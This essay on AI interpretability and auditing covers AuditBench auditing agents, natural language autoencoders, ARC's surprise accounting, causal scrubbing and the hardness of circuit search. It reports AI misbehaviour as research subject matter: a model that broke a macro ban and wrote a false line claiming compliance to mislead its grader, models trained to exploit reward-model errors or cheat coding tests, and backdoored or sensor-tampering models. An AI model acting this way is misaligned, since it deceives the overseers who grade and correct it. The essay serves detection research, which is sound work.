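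The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens in each investigation, it made ten guesses about the fault, and succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. It always had access to chat, and could be given one other tool:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
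| Many replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Many user messages that the target itself generates | 53.2% |
| Many pieces of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools use a second AI model to write a wide range of prompts, and none of the three looks inside the network. Without the second model, these tools did no better than chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could ask the target to continue raw text, it never did.

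Tools that read activations helped in some cases. On models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of these models was biased against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. However, it found the bias in 15 runs with each of two tools that only used prompts. Where the training also penalised confessions, tools that read activations made the agent slightly less successful on average.

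Good evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right answer. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. With the model that cheated on coding tests, the sparse autoencoder found relevant features about programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't think of the right hypothesis.

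The agent can use the same procedure on any model it can talk to, but each finding describes a fault in one model. A correct finding doesn't explain how the weights produce the fault, so it is a much less complete explanation than the one researchers worked out for the Sokoban agent. It may still be enough for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

### Faults that nobody planted

The main objection to this approach is that a tool may find planted faults but miss those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted faults may be unusually easy to find, because brief, targeted training changes a small, readable part of a network, whereas a natural fault could be spread more widely. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to thoughts like "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark while missing every strategic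 deception.

AuditBench gives some support to this objection. When the models had learned their faults from documents, the best tool found them more than 80% of the time. When they had learned the same 14 faults from conversations and the training had penalised confessions, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If results depend this much on how a fault was planted, there is little reason to expect them to hold for faults that nobody planted.

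Another test shows that an NLA's success can depend on which layer of the network it reads. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed a reward model (the model that scores answers during training) would score highly, even where the scoring was mistaken. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA found this motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. None of these agents had access to the training data that had produced the motive. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle. NLAs that read a later layer picked up some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found the motive there, and an investigator looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have that advantage.

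Defenders of partial tools can reply that the tools have already helped with faults that nobody had planted deliberately. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. NLA texts suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied, sometimes before any plausible clue had appeared. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

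The Russian replies were already visible, so the NLA helped to find the cause of a known fault. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, provides a better example of discovery. It used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, then added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The NLA texts described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model hadn't written that in its reasoning.

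Researchers can also test a tool when they don't know the right answer. NLA texts indicated that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognised a test, but if the measurement is sound, the rate should fall when the problems look more like real requests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote 11 sets of tests to be more realistic, and the rate fell or stayed the same in every set, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

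These cases show that partial tools can find natural faults, but nobody knows how many they missed. This matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and an audit detects such faults 22% of the time without false alarms. After a clean audit, the chance of a fault is still about 8%. A detection rate of 58% would lower it to about 4.5%. The detection rate for natural faults is unknown, so developers can't say how much a clean audit should reassure them.

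DeepMind's team recommends that researchers keep looking for ways their proxy tasks could mislead them, and replace any tasks that no longer track the real problem. That should catch some blind spots, but it won't reveal faults that every available tool misses, and such faults may exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry, for instance, that a model with a backdoor may be unable to put the trigger into words, in which case an NLA might not reveal it.

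### Whether cheap investigators would replace a formal method

If AI agents could investigate networks cheaply, explaining each system separately would no longer depend on how many researchers were available. The AuditBench study already involved about 11,600 investigations. Teams of people could not have done that many, not least because a person can't investigate the same model again once they know the answer.

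Repeating an investigation helps less than its success rate suggests, because attempts on the same model tend to succeed or fail together. Ten attempts with a 22% chance of success each would find the fault about 92% of the time only if they were independent. With chat alone, the agent identified one fault, an excessive concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, but almost never identified some others. Ten investigations would also produce 100 guesses, and outside a benchmark there is no answer key to show which one is right.

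Someone would therefore have to test the guesses, and agents can do much of this too, since checking a hypothesis is usually easier than thinking of it. But an explanation can pass such checks and still be incomplete, as happened with the card-shuffling networks. Agents that produced thousands of explanations would probably accept many incomplete ones, so a reliable automatic way of grading explanations would become more valuable.

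The investigators are also learned agents that nobody has verified. An NLA is built from copies of the model it describes, so a deceptive model's NLA might be deceptive too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it may be honest anyway, because training rewards it for including whatever helps to reconstruct the activations. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about how training will turn out, and verification is supposed to check such predictions.

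Agents that are inexpensive to run would weaken one argument for ARC's programme, that people can't explain enough networks by hand. They might also help ARC directly by finding the structural facts that its estimator needs as advice. But ARC wants a method that can estimate whether a model cheats once in a thousand tasks or once in a billion, and an agent that correctly reports that the model sometimes cheats has not made that estimate.

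## Whether one measure can grade explanations of different systems

A developer with thousands of explanations from AI investigators would need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. So far, researchers have mostly used whatever test suited the network. The Sokoban researchers counted how often their edits sent the agent on a detour, Wu and colleagues calculated how much accuracy their explanation could guarantee, and the NLA researchers measured how much of the activations they could recover from a text. These percentages measure different things, so nobody can use them to rank the results. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of interpretability research, finds that most studies use ad hoc evaluations, which makes it hard to compare techniques or measure progress.

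Some approaches don't need a common measure. A researcher who explains one agent by hand can judge the result from her knowledge of the task. Advocates of proof can compare a proof's length with the tightness of its guarantee, and users of partial tools can check whether a tool found the fault. But an automatic search needs a score to optimize, just as training does. If the same search has to work on both a chess program and a language model, the score must also mean the same thing for both.

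One commenter on ARC's overview of its research objected that researchers make progress by finding concepts suited to each phenomenon, such as rough symmetries or behaviour that differs by scale. To answer this objection, ARC needs a score that works even when no one knows those concepts in advance.

### Surprise accounting

ARC proposed surprise accounting in 2024. The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit and a one-in-1,024 event has a surprise of 10 bits. An explanation's score is the sum of two amounts, and lower is better:

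Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation depends on how many things must happen to be true of the network for the explanation to fit. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who accepts the explanation. The two surprises resemble a proof's length and tightness, but they are both measured in bits, so we can add them.

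ARC's example is the eight-input circuit that always outputs TRUE. Each half has seven AND or OR gates, and any input to a gate may pass through a NOT gate first. The total falls as we notice more of the structure:

1. **No explanation.** Each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so each has a surprise of log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.
2. **The final gate.** The final gate is an OR but could have been an AND, so noticing this costs 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, which gives each TRUE output a probability of 0.75. The total is 1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.
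3. **The pattern of NOT gates.** Match each gate input in the upper half with its counterpart in the lower half, and match the final gate's two inputs with each other. This gives 15 pairs. In the eight pairs nearest the start, exactly one member has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both have one or neither does. Noticing this costs 15 bits, in addition to the 1 bit for the final gate. It also means that the two halves tend to disagree, so the final gate is less likely to receive two FALSE inputs. The probability of TRUE rises to 0.78125, and the total is 16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.
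4. **The pattern of AND and OR gates.** Wherever the upper half has an AND, the lower half has an OR, and vice versa. Noticing this for seven pairs of gates costs 7 bits. The lower half must now be the exact negation of the upper half, so the probability of TRUE is 1. The total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

The figure of 0.78125 comes from the correlation within each pair. At the first layer, the members of a pair are always opposites, so their correlation is −1. This correlation carries over to the next layer if the gates they feed are of different types, but averages to zero if the gates are of the same type. Since we don't yet know the types, the correlation halves at each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The probability of TRUE is therefore 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

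The NOT pattern takes 15 bits to specify and saves about 15.08, so it hardly improves the score, but the 23-bit explanation depends on it. A search that kept only changes with a clear benefit might have discarded it. This could be a problem for ARC's plan to set up an explanation with adjustable parts and improve it through gradient descent.

The 23-bit explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect the best explanation to always be a proof. For example, a cryptographic hash function is designed to produce outputs that look random, and the best explanation of its outputs may treat them as random.

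Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length principle, a method of choosing the model that gives the shortest description of some data. But that method would replace the circuit with something like "x₁ or not x₁", which gives the same outputs but doesn't explain why the original circuit produces them.

With a large network, nobody would know in advance that the output is always TRUE. ARC suggests starting from a claim that sampling supports, such as "the output is TRUE at least 99% of the time". The 23-bit explanation would probably still have the lowest total surprise, and it would show that the true figure is 100%. Similarly, ARC hopes an explanation of an agent's common behaviour could help estimate how often it fails in rare cases.

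### Knowing when to stop

A score of 23 bits doesn't by itself show that no better explanation exists. ARC's stopping rule is to compare the total surprise with the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. A designer who had to select one circuit from about 2^k to get the behaviour used k bits of optimisation.

We can count these bits because we know how an ARC researcher built the circuit. He chose the gates in the upper half at random, copied them into the lower half with the changes needed to negate the result, and joined the halves with an OR. Given the upper half, the pattern fixed seven gate types and 14 possible NOT gates in the lower half. It also fixed the type of the final gate and required that both or neither of its inputs have a NOT. That makes 23 choices with two options each, so a random circuit would fit the pattern about once in 8.4 million tries.

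The total surprise matches the optimisation, so we have no reason to expect a better explanation unless the circuit contains an accidental pattern. By contrast, an explanation that stopped at 107 bits would leave 84 bits of surprise that the selection of the circuit can't account for. A coincidence that large is so unlikely that we should keep looking for structure.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, which introduces a collection of tiny trained networks, uses this rule to define "full understanding". An estimate meets the definition if its total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

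The rule is harder to apply to trained networks because nobody knows exactly how much optimisation went into selecting their weights. It is at most the number of bits needed to store the weights, but may be much less. Even for a network with ten parameters, ARC says only that its total of about 40 bits "plausibly" matches the optimisation. The upper limit can still rule out some explanations. Checking every on-off pattern of a deep network separately would take far more bits than its weights contain, so it wouldn't count as full understanding even if it gave the right answer.

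### Accuracy for a given amount of computation

ARC also grades an explanation by the estimate it produces. For example, if a network chooses between ten numbers, we could estimate its accuracy at 10% before analysing it. ARC would call this a mechanistic estimate, but a very crude one. ARC judges an estimate by its squared error and how much computation it took, using sampling as the standard of comparison.

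We can express this grade as a number of samples. If an estimate is as accurate as the average of 10,000 random runs but takes only as much computation as 100, it is 100 times as efficient as sampling. This comparison works for any network with a numerical output to average, and it doesn't require deciding how many bits an explanation contains.

People have to agree on how to count computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* mainly counts arithmetic operations and reports running time separately. This seems fair because matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all the operations in both sampling and the paper's algorithms.

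Outsiders can also use the measure without relying on ARC's judgement of what counts as a good explanation. In AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, contestants receive a network's weights and must predict its neurons' average activations more accurately than a comparable number of sampled runs would.

If TRUE counts as 1 and FALSE as 0, we can give the circuit's explanations both kinds of score:

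| What we have noticed | Total surprise | Estimated average output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 bits | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The final OR gate | 107.25 bits | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 107.17 bits | 0.78125 | About 0.048 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 bits | 1 | 0 |

The measures give the same order, but sampling gets the exact answer from a single run because every run returns TRUE. Judged by squared error alone, one blind test does as well as the complete explanation. Only ARC's undefined requirement that an estimate be mechanistic rules out the blind test.

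A poor explanation can also get a good score by luck. If a network is 95% accurate, someone who guesses 95% will have almost no error. ARC therefore wants to average the error over networks trained from different random seeds. A test that takes less compute is to add enough noise to one network's weights to change its accuracy significantly, then average the error over many noisy copies.

Rare failures create a more serious problem. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* describes a lock that opens on only one combination. Guessing that the probability of opening it is zero takes no work and has a tiny squared error. Similarly, if an agent fails once in a billion runs, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10^−18. Sampling N runs has an expected squared error of about 10^−9/N, so always estimating zero beats sampling with fewer than a billion runs.

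The matching sampling principle would eventually reveal this estimator's flaw because it covers every budget, including those above a billion runs, but a practical test would not. For rare failures, measuring how many times too high or too low an estimate is would make more sense, since zero would then be a very bad guess.

### Swapping activations

Causal scrubbing tests the kind of explanation that researchers work out by hand. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and describe it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. If an explanation is right about what a part of a network depends on, changing everything else about that part's input should not affect the network's behaviour.

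For example, many language models can continue a repeated phrase. If a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later says "Mrs", the model predicts "Dalloway". One explanation is that an attention head records, at "Dalloway", that the previous word was "Mrs". A later head finds a word that followed "Mrs" and predicts it again. If the first head records only the previous word, the model should still predict "Dalloway" when we swap in that head's output from another text with "Mrs" in the same position.

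The full test works as follows:

1. The researchers write the explanation as a diagram of steps and match each step to a part of the network.
2. For each part, they randomly choose another input that should be equivalent according to the explanation, and use the activations from that input. Parts that supposedly don't matter can receive activations from any input.
3. They make all these replacements together and measure the network's loss, which is its average error score.

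The result is the percentage of the loss recovered:

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original) × 100%

L_random is the loss when the network's outputs are shuffled so that they no longer match the right answers. If L_random is 5, the original loss is 1 and the loss after the replacements is 3, the explanation recovers 50%.

ARC once thought causal scrubbing might provide the definition of explanation it needed. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) presents a closely related theory in which an explanation is an understandable algorithm that faithfully simplifies what the network does.

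Causal scrubbing can show that a convincing explanation is incomplete. According to comments on Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, explanations of repeated phrases and of a network that checks whether parentheses balance received scores "like 20% and 50%". But one of the researchers later admitted that he didn't know what these numbers meant. The explanations might have missed only minor details or been too incomplete to be useful. Two explanations can both score 50% and have quite different faults, so a shared scale doesn't necessarily make them comparable.

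Causal scrubbing also doesn't penalize complexity. The claim that everything in the network matters will always recover 100% of the loss, because it doesn't allow any replacements. The opposite claim is that none of the circuit's eight inputs matters. Swapping the inputs would never change the output, but this claim doesn't explain why.

Even a detailed explanation can pass when it is wrong. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial examples whose correct explanations they knew. Correct explanations passed, and the method could measure how wrong an incorrect one was, but some incorrect ones also passed because their errors cancelled. For instance, if the replacements raise the loss by 0.5 on half the inputs and lower it by 0.5 on the rest, the average doesn't change and the explanation recovers 100% of the loss. Comparing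 the results input by input would reveal the errors, but an explanation would then also have to account for the network's random errors.

An explanation's level of detail affects what the test can detect. A reply to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* uses the example of a network that sorts a list. If the explanation treats sorting as a single step, the test can't show which sorting algorithm the network uses. If the explanation sets out the steps of one algorithm and the network uses another, the test should fail.

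### Which language to count in

Surprise accounting penalizes complexity, but the size of the penalty depends on how we describe the network. Specifying the OR gate's type takes 1 bit because ARC assumes that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If there were a third equally likely type, it would take log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. The full explanation includes eight facts about gate types, so its total would rise from 23 bits to about 27.7. A commenter also argued that the count should include the bits needed to specify which gate we are describing. With 15 gates, that could add about 4 bits.

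These changes wouldn't affect the main conclusion, since even 30 bits is far below 107. The stopping rule would still hold with a third gate type if we counted the optimisation under the same assumption. But the NOT pattern's 0.08-bit advantage could easily disappear, and close comparisons between explanations of large networks might be equally fragile.

ARC accepts that its choice of "reference class", the set of circuits that might have occurred, was somewhat arbitrary. It wants to allow explanations that use different reference classes or combine several. In its 2024 reply, ARC said the main problem remained unresolved. Without a rule for choosing the class, a score of 1,000 bits may not mean the same thing for a chess program as for a language model.

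### When a lookup table is enough

ARC thinks a list of a network's memorised answers can be a good enough explanation, even though it might seem too shallow, if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 random yes-or-no answers. The list is 1,000 bits long and leaves no surprise in the behaviour. Selecting weights that give all 1,000 answers also takes about 1,000 bits of optimisation, so the list satisfies the stopping rule.

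When there is a pattern, a list scores worse than an explanation that uses the pattern. Listing the circuit's 256 outputs takes 256 bits, the same as having no explanation, whereas explaining them by how the halves are related takes only 23. Surprise accounting therefore gives a better score to an explanation of how a network generalises, if that can be explained in few enough bits.

This is a sensible answer in principle, but the best explanation found may be a list either because the network memorised its answers or because the search missed the pattern. In the circuit, the 23 bits of optimisation let us tell which is true. For a trained network, we may have only a loose upper limit on the bits of optimisation, and a list could fall below it even though a much better explanation exists. This would matter for verification because a list gives no information about inputs that aren't on it.

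### Why ARC now favours squared error

A good score on any of these measures doesn't guarantee that a person will understand the network better. ARC accepts this because it wants an algorithm to use the explanation. An explanation can also help a person understand a network but score poorly. In its study of a 432-parameter network, ARC worked out what several neurons do but still considers the explanation incomplete, because it doesn't produce a good enough estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC says "ambitious" and "mechanistic" describe its approach well, but "interpretability" perhaps doesn't.

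ARC still defines full understanding in terms of surprise accounting, but in practice it now uses squared error for a given amount of computation, which it finds easier to work with and more relevant to estimating rare failures. It generally considers doing as well as sampling an easier goal than full understanding, though still challenging.

The change also helps with an objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. Most measures of explanation would reward a search that finds this connection. But the search could use up its budget rediscovering physics that the model hasn't learned, and never discover that the model is deceptive. A good measure would have to direct the search towards deception without rewarding it for explaining many irrelevant facts.

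One reply was that training already balances priorities like these, so a score for explanations could use the same balance. The former ARC theorist who raised the objection wasn't convinced, because training only has to produce a model that performs well, while the search for explanations has to expose scheming even if doing so doesn't affect performance.

In 2026 an ARC researcher replied that the new plan no longer needs a score that sets these priorities. The advice π can leave out unstructured details, because the estimator handles them by spending more time on each question. We can then judge the advice by how accurate the estimates are at each budget. ARC therefore doesn't have to decide in advance which facts deserve an explanation, but it still has to find the advice, and it may be hard to tell from an error in the final estimate which structure is missing.

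One measure can guide a search for explanations and another can judge the results. The Redwood Research scientist who was unsure what his scores meant suggested using causal scrubbing to find explanations, then checking whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that make the network fail. Similarly, developers already train language models to predict text but judge them largely by what they can do. ARC could search for explanations with low surprise and judge them by squared error. It reports that these two measures are often closely related, but its worked examples are very small networks.

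## The cost of searching for an explanation

A computer that can score explanations still has to find a good one among an enormous number of candidates. The most direct way is to score every candidate. Researchers have done this only for tiny networks, and even there the search produced many answers rather than one.

### Listing every candidate

An explanation of how a network computes something consists of an algorithm and the part of the network that carries it out. Researchers often start by searching for a circuit, a subset of the network's units that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then try to work out what each unit does. Others start with an algorithm they suspect the network uses and look for units that match its steps.

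Both the subsets of a network's units and the possible interpretations of a circuit soon become too numerous to list. A network with 10 units has 1,024 subsets, and one with 100 has about 10^30. A unit that receives two true-or-false inputs could be computing any of 16 logical functions, so a circuit of five such units has about a million possible interpretations.

In 2025, researchers listed candidate circuits and interpretations for networks small enough to make this feasible. Many different circuits and many different interpretations passed the tests.

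A network can contain more than one complete circuit for the same task. Suppose a network with three hidden units has to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. P outputs 1 when at least one input is on, while Q and R each output 1 when both are on. The network outputs 1 if P − Q − R is greater than zero. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs, and it still does if Q or R alone is removed. P and Q therefore form one complete circuit, and P and R form another.

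The circuit made of P and Q also has more than one interpretation. Its last step could be "P and not Q" or "exactly one of P and Q". These differ only when Q is on and P is off, which never happens, because Q is on only when both inputs are on, and then P is on too. A researcher who forced the units into that state would find that "P and not Q" is the better description, but both descriptions correctly predict every output the network gives in normal use.

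ARC could use either description, since it only wants accurate estimates. The choice matters more to someone who wants to know which of two goals an agent has. In this example the tests covered every input, so the rival explanations must predict the same behaviour from the network. Nobody can test a large network on every input, so explanations that agree on all the tests may predict different behaviour on untested inputs.

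### Which questions about circuits are hard

A method might find a good circuit without listing all the candidates. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined when this is possible. They turned common requests from interpretability researchers into exact computational problems about MLPs and worked out how hard each is in the worst case.

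The basic problem is to find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that produces the same output as the whole network. Without the size limit, the whole network would qualify, so the difficulty comes from requiring a small circuit. If the circuit only has to match the network on one known input, the problem is NP-complete, as is verifying a ReLU network. Running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

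A circuit that has to match the network on all possible inputs is harder to find, because even someone who guesses the right circuit still has to prove that it matches on every input, which is itself difficult. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is among the hardest in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is larger than NP. Researchers can translate the one-input problem into a list of logical clauses and give it to existing solvers that handle such lists well, but they can't do this efficiently for the every-input problem unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the same class.

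In this table, "hard" means that no method is fast in every case, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-complete problems have no fast solution:

| Request | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that gives the network's output | Hard | Harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| A small set of neurons that carries one input's output over to others when researchers copy its activations | Hard | Hard |
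| A small set of neurons that overlaps every circuit for the behaviour | Hard | Hard |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any few neurons from a given group | Hard | Hard |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast | Unknown |
| A circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential | Fast | Unknown |

Adolfi and colleagues also looked for ways around the hard cases. The basic problem can remain hard even when the network has few layers. Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one doesn't help, and neither does accepting a method that succeeds only with high probability. Counting the circuits that work is also hard, so it's difficult to tell whether they are common enough for a random search to succeed. However, testing whether an output stays the same when neurons are removed is manageable if the set of candidate neurons is small, since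 10 neurons have only 1,024 subsets.

The last request in the table, for what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, is the most useful of the easy ones. To find such a circuit, you can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put back the last neuron you deleted. That neuron is essential to the circuit that remains, although many of the others may be unnecessary. This takes at most 1,000 runs for a network of 1,000 neurons, provided the output changes at some point.

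In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced an automatic tool that works in much the same way, removing a component whenever doing so has little effect on the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a fast tool like this is unlikely to find the smallest circuits but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. This could explain why automatic searches often return circuits that have superfluous parts, or that match the network on the test data but fail on other inputs.

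These are worst-case results, and trained networks may have structure that makes them easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, but they think the experiments so far count against it. The results also don't apply directly to ARC's plan, because ARC isn't looking for the smallest set of neurons and allows an explanation to be about as long as the network's weights.

### Comparing the search with training

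Christiano argues that the search is feasible by comparing the computation needed to find an explanation with the computation needed to find the network. In its post on this argument, ARC uses the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and the tendency of the words "happy" and "smile" to occur together. If an explanation of this tendency needs no more than 175 billion parameters, there are no more candidate explanations than candidate networks, so an exhaustive search for the explanation would take no longer than an exhaustive search for the network.

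If a much smaller network can be specified in 20 bits, there are about a million candidate networks, and there are also about a million candidate 20-bit explanations. Anyone with enough compute to search the networks could also search the explanations, as long as scoring an explanation takes no more compute than scoring a network.

Nobody finds large networks by exhaustive search, so Christiano extends the argument to local search, which tries random small changes to a network and keeps those that improve its score. Suppose we have a good explanation of the network at one step, and the next step changes the network by 10 bits. Finding that change would take roughly 1,000 random tries. If the explanation also needs a change of at most 10 bits, updating it takes no more tries than updating the network did. Repeating this at every step would keep the explanation up to date throughout training.

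Gradient descent is harder to analyse because it calculates how to adjust all the weights at once. Christiano thinks that if the argument works for local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent too.

The stepwise argument depends on a good explanation at every step, because a search that fails to explain one change has no good starting point for the next. The search also needs a score that rewards partial progress, which surprise accounting barely did for the pattern of NOT gates in ARC's eight-input circuit.

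### Gliders and the size of an explanation

Christiano doesn't think the premise is true, because an explanation can be much larger than the system it explains. His counterexample comes from the Game of Life, in which every square of an infinite grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce many moving patterns. The best known is the glider, five live squares that reappear after four steps, shifted one square diagonally.

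ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* shows how a pattern like this can explain a model's output. In its example, two sensors, A and B, are 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each fires when its square is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were unrelated, B would fire 100 steps after A on only 0.0001% of steps, but scientists see this on 0.01% of steps, 100 times as often. They train a model to predict the readings. The model fills a large grid at random with 10% of squares alive, then simulates 1,000 steps of the game.

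The simplest heuristic argument about this model treats all the squares as independent, so it predicts no connection between the sensors. Accounting for gliders improves the prediction. The five live cells of a glider have about a 0.004% chance of appearing at any given place in the starting grid. A glider that forms on the right diagonal and meets no debris passes A and reaches B 100 steps later. Including these gliders raises the predicted rate to about 0.004%, which is 40 times the rate for unrelated sensors but less than half the true rate. Counting gliders that form later in the game would bring the prediction closer to the true rate.

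A glider fits in a three-by-three square, so it takes only nine bits to describe. But Christiano considers a correlation that might make sense only in terms of a particular pattern of 250 cells. Recording which cells are alive takes 250 bits, while the rules of the game might fit in 200. There are about 10^15 times as many 250-bit candidates as 200-bit ones, and some explanations could be larger still. A search for the explanation could therefore take far longer than a search for the rules.

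He repairs the argument by counting the computation needed to run the model as well as to find it. Gliders only affect the sensors because they often form by chance. If about one place in 25,000 starts with a glider, a search of random places will find one about as often. The model has to simulate enough of the grid for gliders to matter, so a search that uses as much computation should find them too.

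The repair also helps with larger patterns. If a pattern has 250 cells and exactly 25 must be alive, the probability that it appears at a given place in a random grid is about 5 × 10^−36. No search would find it by chance, but it would also be too rare to affect the sensors noticeably. If the pattern tended to form from simpler debris, a search could find it by running the game.

Christiano conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. He calls this plausible, and says only that ARC hasn't found a clear counterexample. The conjecture is most convincing for patterns that occur often. A model that misbehaves only once it detects the year 2032 may never use the relevant mechanism in ordinary runs, so a search through those runs wouldn't find it. The search would have to find the mechanism in the weights, and for that Christiano still needs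 the stepwise argument.

### When two causes look the same

Christiano thinks a failure to find explanations might be a sign of a more basic problem. Suppose a model can predict the results of actions that keep people safe and of actions that tamper with the sensors so that people only appear safe. Developers need an efficient program that can tell the two kinds of action apart. If no such program exists, they couldn't train one even with perfect labels for every example, and in a sense the model itself wouldn't know that it was tampering.

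Prime numbers provide a small test case. If n is prime, then a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, for every whole number a that isn't a multiple of n. But in rare cases a number that isn't prime, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, also passes this test for every a that shares no factor with it, though for a different reason. Mathematicians have better tests that distinguish the two cases, and Christiano wanted to know whether a program could derive one from the weaker test automatically.

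He expected that an argument showing why good and bad actions are always distinguishable would probably also show why explanations can be found. At the time, he had no strong argument that either claim is true in the worst case.

### Explaining a network while it trains

ARC later built the idea of a parallel search into the matching sampling principle, its conjecture that suitable advice lets a mechanistic estimate do as well as sampling. The main version only requires the advice to exist. ARC acknowledges that this isn't very useful by itself, and offers a "train and explain" version that adds two algorithms:

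- T is the training algorithm. It takes a random seed s, which settles the starting weights and the random choices made in training, and returns the trained weights θ = T(s).
- E is the explaining algorithm. It takes the same seed, so it can follow every step of training, and returns the advice π = E(s).

The conjecture is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G_M, such that for every T there is an E with Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)), such that for every ε greater than zero, G_M is mechanistic, runs in time O(Time(M_θ) / ε²), and satisfies

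E_{c,s}[(G_M(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]]

The E with subscripts still means an average, now over training seeds as well as contexts. The main version is the special case where T and E both have unlimited computation, so T can choose the most difficult weights possible and E can choose the most helpful advice.

Following a network's training could make an explanation much easier to find. Someone who multiplies two large primes already knows the factors that a person given only the product would have to search for. In an example from ARC, the training algorithm tries many random sets of weights until it finds one whose average output happens to be unusually high. Nothing in the finished network's structure explains the high average, but an algorithm that saw how training chose the weights can record in its advice that they are unusual.

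ARC requires π to be short partly to limit computation. It wants to adjust π by gradient descent during training, and if π is about as long as θ, each adjustment should take about as much time as adjusting the network.

If finding π takes as much time as finding θ, the total training time doubles. Researchers call the extra resources needed to make a system safe an alignment tax, and ARC calls a tax of 100% "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". That is reasonable if the estimate does prevent a catastrophe. But the formal statement doesn't limit the tax to 100%. O(Time(T)) allows any constant multiple, so an explaining algorithm could always take 50 times as long as training. The accuracy requirement is also an average over training seeds, so the advice could be poor for the particular network a company ends up with.

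ARC has tried to find advice this way for an MLP with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. The advice consists of tables of coefficients for a polynomial that approximates the sum the network computes just before its final nonlinearity. ARC believes an algorithm can learn these tables during gradient descent. In 2025, it was still working on how to turn them into an estimate efficiently when the hidden layer isn't enormous compared with the input.

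ARC also suggests a more general approach, where the advice is a shorter program that quickly reconstructs the network. If structure always makes a network compressible, this program would capture the structure the estimator needs. But it is unclear whether an explaining algorithm could find the program in the time that training takes.

### Dividing a limited budget

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, the theorist who left ARC in January 2025, gives the full plan about a 0% chance of working, while his former colleagues usually give it 10–20%. He thinks some parts may be impossible, but he mostly objects that the plan is extremely ambitious and that ARC doesn't yet know what the necessary pieces would look like.

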